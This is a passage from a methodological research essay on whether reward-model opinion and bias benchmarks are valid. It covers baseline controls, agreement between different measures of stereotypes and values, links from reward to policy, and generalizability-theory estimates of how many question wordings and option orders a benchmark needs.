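The last step is to see how much agreement between the models remains once a baseline is taken into account. If r is the correlation between two models' rankings of the groups, and b is the correlation of each with the baseline ranking, the remaining agreement is the partial correlation:

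(r − b²) / (1 − b²)

The six similar models in Elle's study have an average r of 0.92. The table shows what different values of b would imply.

| Correlation with the baseline (b) | Remaining agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.96 | About 0 |

The baseline would have to match the models' rankings very closely to explain all their agreement. Even a correlation of 0.9 with those rankings would leave a good deal unexplained. A correlation of 0.5 or less would count heavily against the hypothesis and strengthen Elle's interpretation.

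UltraRM provides another check on the hypothesis. Its ranking of the groups is unrelated to the other six models' rankings, so if the hypothesis is right, it should also differ from both baselines. This would suggest that UltraRM's preferences are strong and systematic enough to outweigh the groups' built-in advantages. If UltraRM matched a baseline and the other six didn't, the hypothesis would be wrong about all seven.

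Survey researchers hoped that differences between groups would stay the same when a question's wording changed. They did for some wording changes but not others. Relative alignment also needs this kind of testing.

### Shared data and base models

Even if the agreement survives both baselines, the seven models don't provide seven independent pieces of evidence. Three of them, the DeBERTa model and the two Pythia models, come from OpenAssistant, and the two Pythia models also start from the same family of language models. Any pattern in OpenAssistant's data or base models could appear several times in the results.

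OpenAssistant alone can't account for the common ranking. It developed three of the six similar models, and three other developers made one each, so only three of the 15 pairs share a developer. But different developers can train on the same public preference data, so four is only an upper limit on the number of independent sources.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, across 24 models, those with higher scores on RewardBench were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race and religion, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. When they compared models only with others from the same base-model family, the correlations fell to −0.06 and −0.01, so the apparent link came mostly from differences between families. Treating the 24 models as independent would therefore greatly overstate the evidence that higher-scoring models avoid stereotypes more.

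Reward models with related training data and base models don't always share preferences, though. INF-ORM-70B's training data derives from Skywork-8B's, and both models start from Llama 3.1. But Skywork-8B scored "he" above "she" in 73% of pairs, while INF-ORM-70B did so in 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

If two reward models inherit the same view on taxes from one base model, they do share an opinion, and both may pass it on to the policies trained with them. But their agreement can't show that human feedback generally leads to that opinion. Christian, Thompson and colleagues have already argued that reward models inherit value biases from pretraining. Models can also inherit a habit, such as favouring short answers or the first option listed, and then they would agree without sharing an opinion.

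Researchers could separate these influences by training nine reward models, one for each combination of three base models and three preference datasets. Of the 36 possible pairs, nine would share only a base model, nine would share only a dataset and 18 would share neither. If the datasets didn't overlap and the base models came from different developers, strong agreement among the 18 pairs would be hard to attribute to shared base models or data. Without new training, researchers can at least leave out pairs from the same family and see whether the average correlation falls.

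### What would count as a shared opinion

The most direct evidence of a shared opinion would be that reward models give the highest reward to the same answers on the same items. This comparison doesn't involve demographic groups or depend on scale, so an evenly divided group or a meaningless multiplier can't affect it. The agreement should hold when researchers reword the items and reorder the options, and it should exceed what a shared preference for short or common answers would produce.

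Elle did compare the models' opinion distributions with one another, but that comparison also depends on the scale of the rewards. The two models in the invented example prefer opposite answers, yet their alignment with each other is 0.84. It would be 0.10 if their rewards were ten times as large.

To link a shared opinion to particular groups, researchers need items on which the groups are equally divided but lean in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another answer "yes". A model with flat scores, which gives both answers an equal share, has an alignment of 0.90 with each group. A model that gives "yes" a share of 52% scores 0.92 with the first group and 0.88 with the second, and the difference can come only from its preference for "yes". If several unrelated models favoured the same group over many such items, a shared tendency to match evenly divided people would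 not be enough to explain it.

The preference should also be large compared with the model's reactions to irrelevant details. *RewardBench 2* (2025) makes a similar comparison on questions with several correct answers, testing whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct ones. An opinion test could check whether the gap between "for" and "against" is larger than the gaps between different phrasings of "for". Multiplying all of a model's rewards by the same number scales these gaps equally, so the comparison works for both Eurus-7B and ArmoRM-8B.

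The size of the gaps between rewards also affects training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if the responses the policy is likely to write all receive similar rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies their variance by 100, so developers commonly normalise rewards before comparing models. Normalising puts two models on a similar overall scale, but it doesn't widen the gaps on one survey item relative to the rest. Two reward models could therefore prefer the same answer to a tax question, but perhaps only one would train a policy to give it.

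## Do different measures of the same opinion agree?

Different measures agree on some of the values reward models favour and disagree on others. Several kinds of test show the same contrast between reward models built on Meta's Llama language models and those built on Google's Gemma, but two tests of gender bias give conflicting results for the same reward models. There is much less evidence on whether a survey score predicts which full replies a reward model prefers, or which views a policy learns from that model.

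Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree. If a reward model favours higher taxes, it should score "yes" above "no" on a survey item, and score a reply arguing for higher taxes above one arguing against them. Agreement is more convincing when the measures work in different ways. Two multiple-choice surveys could agree only because the model scores the first option higher in both, but a comparison of full replies wouldn't have that fault. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because one measure may be faulty or the two may be measuring different things.

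### Words for freedom and words for love

The strongest evidence for a stable value comes from the 2026 study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They expanded the earlier "greatest thing ever" question into 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations such as "ever", "of all time" and "in the world".

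The answers were words from a list that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". The comparison used the median rank of each group instead of the raw rewards, so the models' different reward scales could not affect the result.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words (about individual goals) higher and communion words (about relationships) lower than the Gemma models did. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. Even so, the Llama models averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words (3.67 versus 2.33). The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

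A model that simply favours the word "freedom" would also rank it high on the prompts about the worst thing, while a model that values freedom should rank it low. On these prompts, the difference between the two families did reverse, with the Llama models ranking communion words higher and the Gemma models ranking agency words higher.

A second word list, covering five moral values, did less well on this check. With the "best" prompts, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with the "worst" prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher with both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a moral view. A study using only the "best" prompts would have reported five differences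 in values, four of them on weak evidence.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Reward models start as copies of language models, so the difference could come from those language models. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same contrast, including its reversal when the question was about the worst thing. The contrast also appeared in earlier versions of both models that had been trained only to predict text.

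They then compared the two language models in another way. Training a policy with a reward model raises the probability of high-reward words, and this calculation can run backwards. If Llama is treated as a policy that somebody trained from Gemma, the change in a word's probability reveals the reward that would have produced it. For each word, they calculated

score = average of the two probabilities × log(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability)

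Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 60% of the time and Gemma 10%. The score is the average of the two probabilities times the log of their ratio, 0.35 × log(6), or about 0.63. Multiplying by the average keeps the score low for words that neither model would ever write, even when the ratio of their tiny probabilities is enormous.

To check that the score works, researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Those ten words scored highest when the prompts used the same chat format as the training. In the original models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

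This agreement between reward scores and word probabilities is much better evidence than agreement between two similar prompts. But the ten reward models differ in other ways, including size. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama models have between 3 and 8 billion. To rule out these differences as explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same settings and preference data for both.

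With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further tests with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to largely remove it. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the Llama models at the largest amount of data. Another developer's Llama and Gemma models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

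The evidence therefore supports a lasting difference between families on one pair of values. Nearly all of it comes from one-word answers, although Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring replies of several tokens found similar patterns. They suggest that the difference carries over to policies, but they didn't train one to test this. They cite a 2026 study by Murthy and colleagues that traced value trade-offs in language models during RLHF. The choice of base model had a lasting effect there too, though it was largest at the start and then shrank.

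### Two tests of gender bias

The results for gender bias are much less consistent. The table compares Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results for five reward models on WinoGender and on the gender items of StereoSet, all with the original templates. Scores are converted to percentages, where 50% means no preference.

| Reward model | "She" scored above "he" (WinoGender) | Gender stereotype scored higher (StereoSet) |
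|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 27% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 51% | 67% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 63% |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 52% |
| Eurus-7B | 65% | 64% |

ArmoRM-8B looks the least biased of the five on WinoGender and the most biased on StereoSet. Skywork-8B and Eurus-7B lean in opposite directions on WinoGender but favour stereotypes equally often on StereoSet. Adding an instruction to the template changed ArmoRM-8B's balanced WinoGender result to a preference for "he".

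Across 16 reward models, the size of the gender bias on StereoSet had a correlation of only 0.38 with its size on WinoGender. This was not statistically significant. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.75, so the two measures could be unrelated or fairly closely related. On StereoSet, 12 models significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite. On WinoGender, six leaned towards "he", four towards "she" and six showed no clear lean. Three of those last six favoured stereotypes on StereoSet.

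The two tests may measure different things, although Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat them as diagnostics for the same bias. The WinoGender percentage shows whether a model prefers one pronoun overall. A model that followed the stereotype every time, scoring "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for engineers, could still get 50%. ArmoRM-8B split the 60 occupations almost evenly between the two pronouns. Its reward gaps were so small that many of these choices may have been close to random, but a stereotyped pattern would also be consistent with the published averages.

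A fairer comparison would test whether ArmoRM-8B scores "she" higher, relative to "he", in occupations with a larger share of women. If it doesn't, the conflict with StereoSet would be real. If it does, the two tests would agree, and only the summary of the WinoGender results would have been misleading.

Elle found a similar conflict between StereoSet and BBQ, the other test for stereotypes. On BBQ, Beaver and the DeBERTa model tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while UltraRM was among the most accurate. On StereoSet, UltraRM chose the stereotype most often, and Beaver and the DeBERTa model showed almost no preference among the three continuations. BBQ sometimes states the correct answer in the text, so a model has to read carefully to do well. A weak model may therefore look prejudiced on BBQ and neutral on StereoSet because it doesn't understand the text in either test.

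Repeating the same test gives more consistent results. UltraRM also had the strongest overall preference for stereotypes among the 27 models Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested on StereoSet, although they used a different template from Elle's. So the StereoSet result for UltraRM is repeatable, but UltraRM's BBQ results still don't confirm it.

### Totals that hide opposite biases

Two measures can also seem to disagree because one averages opposite biases together. Skywork-8B looks neutral over all the StereoSet pairs, but its results differ considerably from one kind of stereotype to another.

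| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Continuation that contradicts the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The model prefers stereotypes about gender and professions but avoids those about race, and the two effects almost cancel out. It also seems to avoid stereotypes about religion, but this result is uncertain because there are so few pairs. INF-ORM-70B has a similar pattern and a total of 47%.

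The total also depends on how many pairs the dataset contains on each topic. If StereoSet had 976 pairs about gender and 242 about race, instead of the reverse, Skywork-8B's total would fall from 49% to 42% without any change in the model. A second test with a different mix of topics could therefore give a different total even if it agreed with StereoSet on every topic.

Political scores also depend on which topics a questionnaire covers. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models' political lean varied by topic, so a questionnaire mostly about taxes could make the same models look centrist or conservative. Comparing measures topic by topic avoids this problem, as long as each topic has enough items.

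### From survey answers to full replies

Users read full replies, so a survey score is more useful if it predicts which replies a reward model prefers. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this. It matched each of 24 World Values Survey items with a real user's question on the same subject from PRISM. GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each question that implied opposite answers to the survey item without mentioning it, and rewrote the replies in 16 styles that varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

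The researchers tested six models, only two of which were trained reward models, both from Skywork. The other four were language models instructed to choose between replies. With no information about the user, all six tended to prefer replies with secular values, such as those that gave God little importance or showed little national pride. They also leaned moderately towards self-expression, which includes putting quality of life above economic and physical security. The models differed more on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people.

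This lean is broadly consistent with the left-leaning preferences that Fulay and colleagues found in older reward models. It is less consistent with Elle's conclusion that reward models align best with Southerners and people with less education, since Southerners are on average more religious than other Americans. The two studies used different models and questions, so the conflict doesn't show which is wrong. But Elle's ranking of groups may partly reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread, which doesn't affect a direct choice between two replies.

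Choosing between two replies is also an imperfect measure of opinion. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the replies don't always take opposite sides. On abortion, for example, one might only be more neutral than the other, so a model could choose it because it prefers neutral replies. GPT-4o may also write more persuasively for one side. Human reviewers judged 98.6% of a sample of the data valid. Their review included checking whether each reply expressed the intended value, but that doesn't prove that the two sides were equally well written.

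Style may be the largest obstacle to predicting which of two full replies a reward model will prefer. In another test, the researchers gave six models a description of the user's values and preferred style, then offered one reply that matched only the values and another that matched only the style. On average, the models chose the reply that matched the style more often, by about 33 percentage points. For one of the Skywork reward models, the difference was 46.6 points. Survey options are short and similar in style, so a reward model's preference among them could be real and still have little effect on its choice between a warm reply and a formal one.

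Ghate and colleagues didn't score the answers to the original survey items, so their results can't show whether those scores would have predicted the models' choices. Their materials would make this fairly easy to test. A researcher could score the survey answers and the matching replies with the same reward model, average the replies' rewards over all 16 styles, and check whether the same side scores higher on both measures.

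To test whether the two measures agree, it would be better to check whether the items with the largest reward gaps on the survey also have the largest gaps between full replies. Counting how often both measures favour the same side would not be enough, because they could match often by chance. If both favoured the secular side on 80% of items but were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The 24 items could be enough to detect a strong relationship, but detecting a moderate one would require more.

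### From the reward to the policy

A model trained on a reward with a political lean can acquire the same lean. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward whose lean they could set. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a long list of behaviours, such as arguing for a liberal position or overstating certainty. A language model scored each reply on 89 of these behaviours, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores.

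The researchers then raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. For each prompt, they picked the reply with the highest reward from a fixed set and trained three open language models to imitate the chosen replies. As the weights shifted, all three models' answers became more conservative, including on political topics left out of the training. The range of positions was about as wide as that among the existing models they tested for comparison.

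This experiment supports the claim that a policy picks up the lean of the reward used to train it. It doesn't test whether surveys measure a reward's lean accurately, because the researchers set the lean by hand and never surveyed the reward. They also trained on selected replies instead of using reinforcement learning, which optimizes the reward more strongly and could have other effects.

A second experiment used ordinary neural reward models. Gaebler and colleagues asked which of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, suited a person. They then changed some of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. The more labels they changed, the more often the trained policies recommended jobs that matched the person's gender. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. An audit that detected this preference in the reward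 model could therefore have given a useful warning, but nobody ran StereoSet or WinoGender on these reward models to see whether either would have detected it.

Other parts of the reward can affect a policy's politics. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on helpfulness, some policies became more liberal, especially a Gemma policy trained with a strong conservative weight. A survey that measured only the political part of that reward would have missed this effect.

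Research on the general quality of reward models also suggests caution about assuming that different measures agree. *RewardBench 2* strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several replies, but success in reinforcement learning also depends on whether the reward model and the policy belong to the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track policy quality more closely than those of other benchmarks, so the choice of test items affects how well a benchmark predicts policy quality.

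*R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks and were each used to train the same starting policy. One policy kept improving, while the other's performance collapsed even though its reward kept rising. Since reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce policies that differ this much in general ability, we can't assume that reward models with similar survey scores will produce policies with similar political views.

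### Do equal rankings give equal outcomes?

Two reward models that agree on a survey may still teach a policy different opinions. To teach the same ones, they would have to rank the texts the policy actually writes in the same order, with similar reward gaps between them. The need for similar gaps contradicts Elle's claim that reward models with the same preference rankings always produce the same policy.

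A policy seldom answers a question about taxes with just "yes" or "no". It might argue for a tax rise, argue against one, or set out both sides. In the following invented example, two reward models both score "yes" above "no" on the survey item and the reply in favour above the reply against. They differ only in how they score the balanced reply, which the survey doesn't offer. The last two columns are calculated from the formula for the best policy, with β = 1.

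| Policy's reply | Share before training | Reward from A | Reward from B | Share after training with A | Share after training with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 30% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 57% | 7% |
| Against | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 3% |
| Balanced | 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 35% | 90% |

Training with reward model A produces a policy that argues for higher taxes more than half the time, while training with B produces one that nearly always presents both sides. The survey would have shown no difference between the two reward models' rankings.

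Razin and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading if the benchmark's texts are very different from those it scores during training, which are only the policy's own replies to the training prompts. They also prove that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another, because it might give clearly different rewards to the first policy's usual replies but nearly equal rewards to the second's. The effect of a reward model's opinion therefore depends partly on the policy it trains.

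Elle leaves training policies to future work. With less compute, a researcher could first sample many replies from the starting policy to questions about the survey topics, label the view each reply expresses, and score every reply with each reward model. If the reward models rank these replies as the survey suggests, and by similar margins, the survey result is more likely to hold for the trained policy. Because the policy's replies change during training, the researcher would need to repeat the check on later versions.

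## What should an opinion benchmark have to show?

Before attributing an opinion to a reward model, researchers should show that the result doesn't depend on one wording, one order of the options or one way of converting the scores. The testing needed depends on the claim. Establishing a view on a single question requires many versions of that question, while a general lean requires fewer versions but more controls for biases that affect every item. No known reward model study has run all the necessary checks on survey questions. Running them on all 493 of Elle's items would take about 150,000 scores per model, roughly 1.6 times as many as Elle's test on BBQ.

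### Eight checks

The experiments on people, language models and reward models point to eight checks. The table lists the error each check catches and whether each of three kinds of claim needs it. "On a sample" means researchers can run the check on some of the items to estimate the size of the error.

| Check | Error it catches | One item | Overall lean | Ranking of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
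| Several paraphrases of the question | A result that holds for one phrasing only | Essential | On a sample | On a sample |
| Reversed questions | A preference for "yes" or for agreeing | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| All option orders, or a balanced set | A preference for a position in the list | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| A version without the option list | A reaction to the list itself | Optional | Optional | Optional |
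| Several wordings of each option | A preference for long or common words | Essential | On a sample | On a sample |
| Rescoring identical inputs | Rounding errors | Essential | Optional | Optional |
| Baseline scores | A match that needs no opinion | Optional | Optional | Essential |
| Conversational text | An opinion that appears only in survey format | Depends | Depends | Depends |

Some bad paraphrases may favour "yes" on one question and "no" on another, so their effects can cancel out in an average over hundreds of items. But a general preference for "yes" will still bias the average unless "yes" supports each side equally often.

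A claim about a single item needs the most versions of that item, because it can't rely on averaging across items. The item also needs to be scored more than once, since rounding errors alone can reverse a small gap. Researchers have to check that the model scores the text again each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models judge the same responses three times and found that 99.8% of the repeats at first returned a stored copy of an earlier answer. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

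A response bias in the model can also distort rankings of groups if people in some groups have a similar bias. In Gallup's telephone polls, the order of the options affected people with less education more, and agree–disagree questions can change how answers vary with education. A reward model that favours "yes" or options in a certain position might therefore match less educated people's answers without reflecting their views. Nobody has tested whether this contributes to Elle's finding about people with less formal education.

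Flat and shuffled scores show how well each group would match a model with no opinions, but it also helps to know the best score a model could get. Williams and colleagues measured both limits when they tested whether Phi-3-mini, answering as members of different groups, reproduced how people's answers to different questions are related. The pattern in shuffled human answers had a correlation of about 0 with the real pattern, while the patterns in two random halves of the respondents had a correlation of 0.999 with each other. Phi-3-mini reached 0.158, much closer to the shuffled answers than to a second sample of people.

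The test on conversational text is needed if the claim is about what users will read, but not if it is only about how a reward model scores survey answers. The version without the option list is optional because it can't settle much by itself. If removing the list changes the ranking, the list had an effect, but the people in the survey saw the options too.

### Generalizability theory

In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out a way to calculate how many versions are enough. Their approach, generalizability theory, splits measurement error by its source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that older methods put all error into a single term. Those methods therefore can't show whether a researcher should add questions, raters or occasions.

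The researcher first decides which versions of the test would be equally acceptable, then estimates how well a result from a few of them would hold for the rest.

Suppose several reward models score several two-sided items, each in a number of wordings and orders. For every version, the researcher subtracts the reward for the answer against from the reward for the answer in favour. Dividing each model's gaps by their typical size keeps a model with large rewards from dominating. The variance of the gaps then has six parts:

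- M, because some models favour one side more than others do across all items
- I, because all the models favour one side more on some items than on others
- MI, because a model can have a view on an item that neither its general lean nor the other models' views would predict
- W, because the wording changes the gap
- O, because the order of the options changes the gap
- R, the residual, which includes scoring noise and effects that appear only when a certain wording meets a certain order

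A model's view on an item is the gap that would remain after averaging over every acceptable wording and order. The first three parts describe how these views differ, so together they form the signal, S = M + I + MI. If the researcher averages over n wordings and k orders, then

reliability = S / (S + W/n + O/k + R/(n × k))

The result ranges from 0 to 1. In this invented example, M is 0.1, I is 0.3 and MI is 0.6, so S is 1. W is 0.6, and O and R are each 0.2.

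| Wordings | Orders | Versions of the item | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 0.92 |

Testing one wording in all 24 orders is a poor use of effort, because adding orders doesn't reduce W. Testing four wordings in a single order works better and takes a sixth as many versions. Eight wordings in four orders would be enough for most purposes, since going to 16 wordings adds only 0.03.

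Even with a reliability of 0.88, the preferred answer on some items remains uncertain. The standard error of an item's average gap is the square root of the error terms, which is 0.36 with eight wordings and four orders. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.7 either side of the average. An average gap of 1.5 would clearly favour one answer, but with a gap of 0.5 the model could actually favour the other.

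### Why more items can't replace more templates

A similar calculation applies to a model's overall lean, except that all the items usually share one template. If the template moves some reward models to the left and others to the right, adding items won't remove this effect. The reliability of a comparison between models' leans then can't exceed M / (M + T), where M is the variance of the models' true leans and T is the variance of the template's effect. With M at 0.10 and T at 0.05, the limit is 0.67. Averaging over four templates divides T by four and raises the limit to 0.89.

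Anand used 350,000 judgments to measure this kind of limit for benchmarks in which a language model judges other models' responses. On MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks, adding more tasks could not raise the reliability of a single judge's scores above 0.60 when the possible judges were a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.80.

More data can make the stated uncertainty less accurate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared the results from one judge and one prompt with the average over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons between chatbots, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained that average about as often as they should. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around the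 result of one set-up. An opinion benchmark with hundreds of items but only one template has the same weakness.

### Estimating the variances

A researcher can estimate W, O and the other values in the formula from a small pilot study, which should include more than three or four wordings. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simulated example in which three language models rate 120 pieces of writing using four versions of the instructions. The estimated variance from the instructions was 0.053, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also warns that three phrasings give an imprecise estimate.

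Rescoring the same text doesn't estimate W. In Kishore's example, repeated ratings with the same model and instructions agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once the calculation allowed for other models and instructions. The gap could be even larger for reward models, which give the same text almost exactly the same score every time.

Wording matters very little in some tasks. When Messing gave language models the knowledge test MMLU with four versions of the prompt, average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. In ratings of whether responses were safe, prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but another 12.4% came from wording affecting some judges differently from others. Evidence that prompts hardly matter has to cover these differences between judges as well as the average effect. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026)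 makes the same point. If a paraphrase raises "yes" in one reward model and lowers it in another, an average over both will look stable.

High reliability also doesn't show that the scores measure an opinion. Kishore built a preference for longer responses into the simulated ratings, and the averaged ratings still had a reliability of 0.93 and agreed with the human raters about as well as those raters agreed with each other. In the formula for reward models, a steady preference for longer answers would count as part of S, so a benchmark needs reversed questions and matched option wordings however many versions the researcher averages.

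### The cost for 493 items

The table estimates the cost of running all eight checks on every item in Elle's study, assuming four options per item. The eight wordings are the original and seven paraphrases. The four orders form a Latin square.

| What the reward model scores | Scores per item | Scores for 493 items |
|---|---|---|
| Eight wordings of the question in four orders | 128 | 63,104 |
| Two reversed questions in four orders | 32 | 15,776 |
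| Eight wordings without the option list | 32 | 15,776 |
| Four new wordings of the options in four orders | 64 | 31,552 |
| The original wording in four orders, rescored twice | 32 | 15,776 |
| The options without the question | 4 | 1,972 |
| Sixteen conversational replies | 16 | 7,888 |
| Total | 308 | 151,844 |

Flat and shuffled baselines need no new scores. The total number of scores is 77 times what a single template requires, but a university could easily compute them. Elle's BBQ test took about 94,000 scores per model, and Elle ran the whole study on eight graphics cards with 10 GB of memory each.

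Checking the wording would probably cost more than the computing. The design needs 13 new versions of each item, or 6,409 in all. If two people each spent a minute on every version, they would need about 214 hours in total. Someone would also have to check the conversational replies.

Narrower claims need far fewer scores. A claim about one item takes 308. To measure an overall lean, a researcher could score each item in its original and reversed form, with two orders of the options, and run the full set of checks on 50 randomly chosen items. This would take about 23,000 scores. For a safety benchmark, Messing estimated that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

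### What existing standards ask for

The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members to publish the exact wording and presentation of their questions when they release results, along with any earlier material that could have influenced the answers. Within 30 days of a request, they must also supply the size of each subgroup and enough detail for others to recalculate an index.

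A reward model study could easily meet equivalent rules by publishing the full template, the order of the options, any line added before the question, the formula that converts the scores, and how it treats answers such as "neither". Elle already publishes the template, a complete example and the code.

Disclosure doesn't make a measurement reliable, though, because a pollster could publish the full wording of a question that nobody had tested. AAPOR's code forbids members from knowingly choosing methods that mislead, but leaves recommendations on research design to other documents.

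The 2026 code also says that words such as "poll" and "survey" should not be used for data created by AI. This rule is mainly about simulated respondents, but the reason for it applies to reward models too. A reader who sees that 52% of a "survey" chose "a somewhat good thing" will assume that the figure refers to people.

Researchers should also disclose the versions they tried and didn't use. Messing cites a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues, which found that deliberately choosing the language model and prompt could reverse 68% of statistically significant results in text analysis. The simplest protection is to choose the wordings and orders before scoring anything, then report the results for all of them.

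Standards for AI benchmarks come closer to requiring actual tests. After reviewing existing benchmarks, Bean and colleagues drew up a checklist that includes measuring the effect of the answer format, adding reordered or reworded versions of the inputs, and reporting uncertainty for the main scores. It also includes a comparison with existing measures of the same thing, which only 35.2% of the reviewed benchmarks had. They point out that an exam for people would seldom repeat a question in several phrasings, but language models are sensitive enough to phrasing to make this worthwhile.

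*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second figure is less certain because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The equivalent for opinions is the difference between how a model scored these 493 items and whether it leans left. NIST advises researchers to state which quantity they are estimating and what they assume.

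These standards are voluntary and recent. NIST said consistent practices were only beginning to emerge in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its request for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing. Many researchers don't yet meet even the simplest requirement. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, at most about a fifth stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

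### Which checks have reward model studies passed?

The table separates Elle's study, which used survey questions, from studies of reward models on other material.

| Check | Survey questions | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| Several paraphrases of the question | Not run | Zhou and Li found that no model kept the same ranking across three phrasings in more than 60.4% of cases |
| Reversed questions | Not run | Christian and colleagues' 2026 results passed for words about individual goals and relationships, but for only one of five moral values |
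| Option orders | One item, with at most five shuffled orders and no clear result | Fein and colleagues found large order effects on some knowledge questions |
| No option list | One item, with no clear result | Ghazaryan and Dönmez used prompts that list no options |
| Several wordings of each option | Not run | Ghazaryan and Dönmez's StereoSet results survived a change in the length of the irrelevant sentences |
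| Rescoring | Not run | At most 4.3% of decisions changed on StereoSet, but up to 20% did on WinoGender |
| Baseline scores | A comparison with random rankings only | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared groups with an even split, but for language models |
| Conversational text | PRISM replies, not matched to the survey items | Ghate and colleagues matched replies to survey items but didn't score the survey answers |

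Reward model measurements have not clearly passed any of these checks on survey questions. They have passed some on other material, but those passes come from different models and subjects. A reward model that gives steady results on stereotypes could still react strongly to the order of survey options, so the passes can't be combined.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez do more than most to report uncertainty. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for their bias scores by resampling the pairs of texts 10,000 times. These intervals account for the choice of pairs but not the choice of template, which greatly changed their ethics results.

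### Objections to strict requirements

Pew's respondents answered only one wording of each question, so averaging a reward model's scores over eight wordings would weaken the comparison with them. The original wording should stay the main one, but the other wordings can show how much to trust the result.

Suppose 60% of a group say "yes" and the model gives "yes" an 82% share under the original wording, so its alignment with the group is 0.78. If the model's share ranges from 57% to 85% under the paraphrases, its alignment ranges from 0.75 to 0.97. A researcher who reports only the 0.78 hides how much it depends on phrasing. People have answered a few questions in more than one wording, and the General Social Survey's experiments on government spending would let researchers check whether rewording shifts a reward model's scores in the same direction as people's answers.

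Some rewordings change a question's meaning, in which case a stable score would be a fault. For example, "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" belong in separate items. Kishore treats a paraphrase that changes what is being measured as a different instrument, and advises having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data. A researcher who checked equivalence after seeing the scores could dismiss every paraphrase that changed the result as a change in meaning. Paraphrases nearly identical to the original, however, make the scores look more stable than they are.

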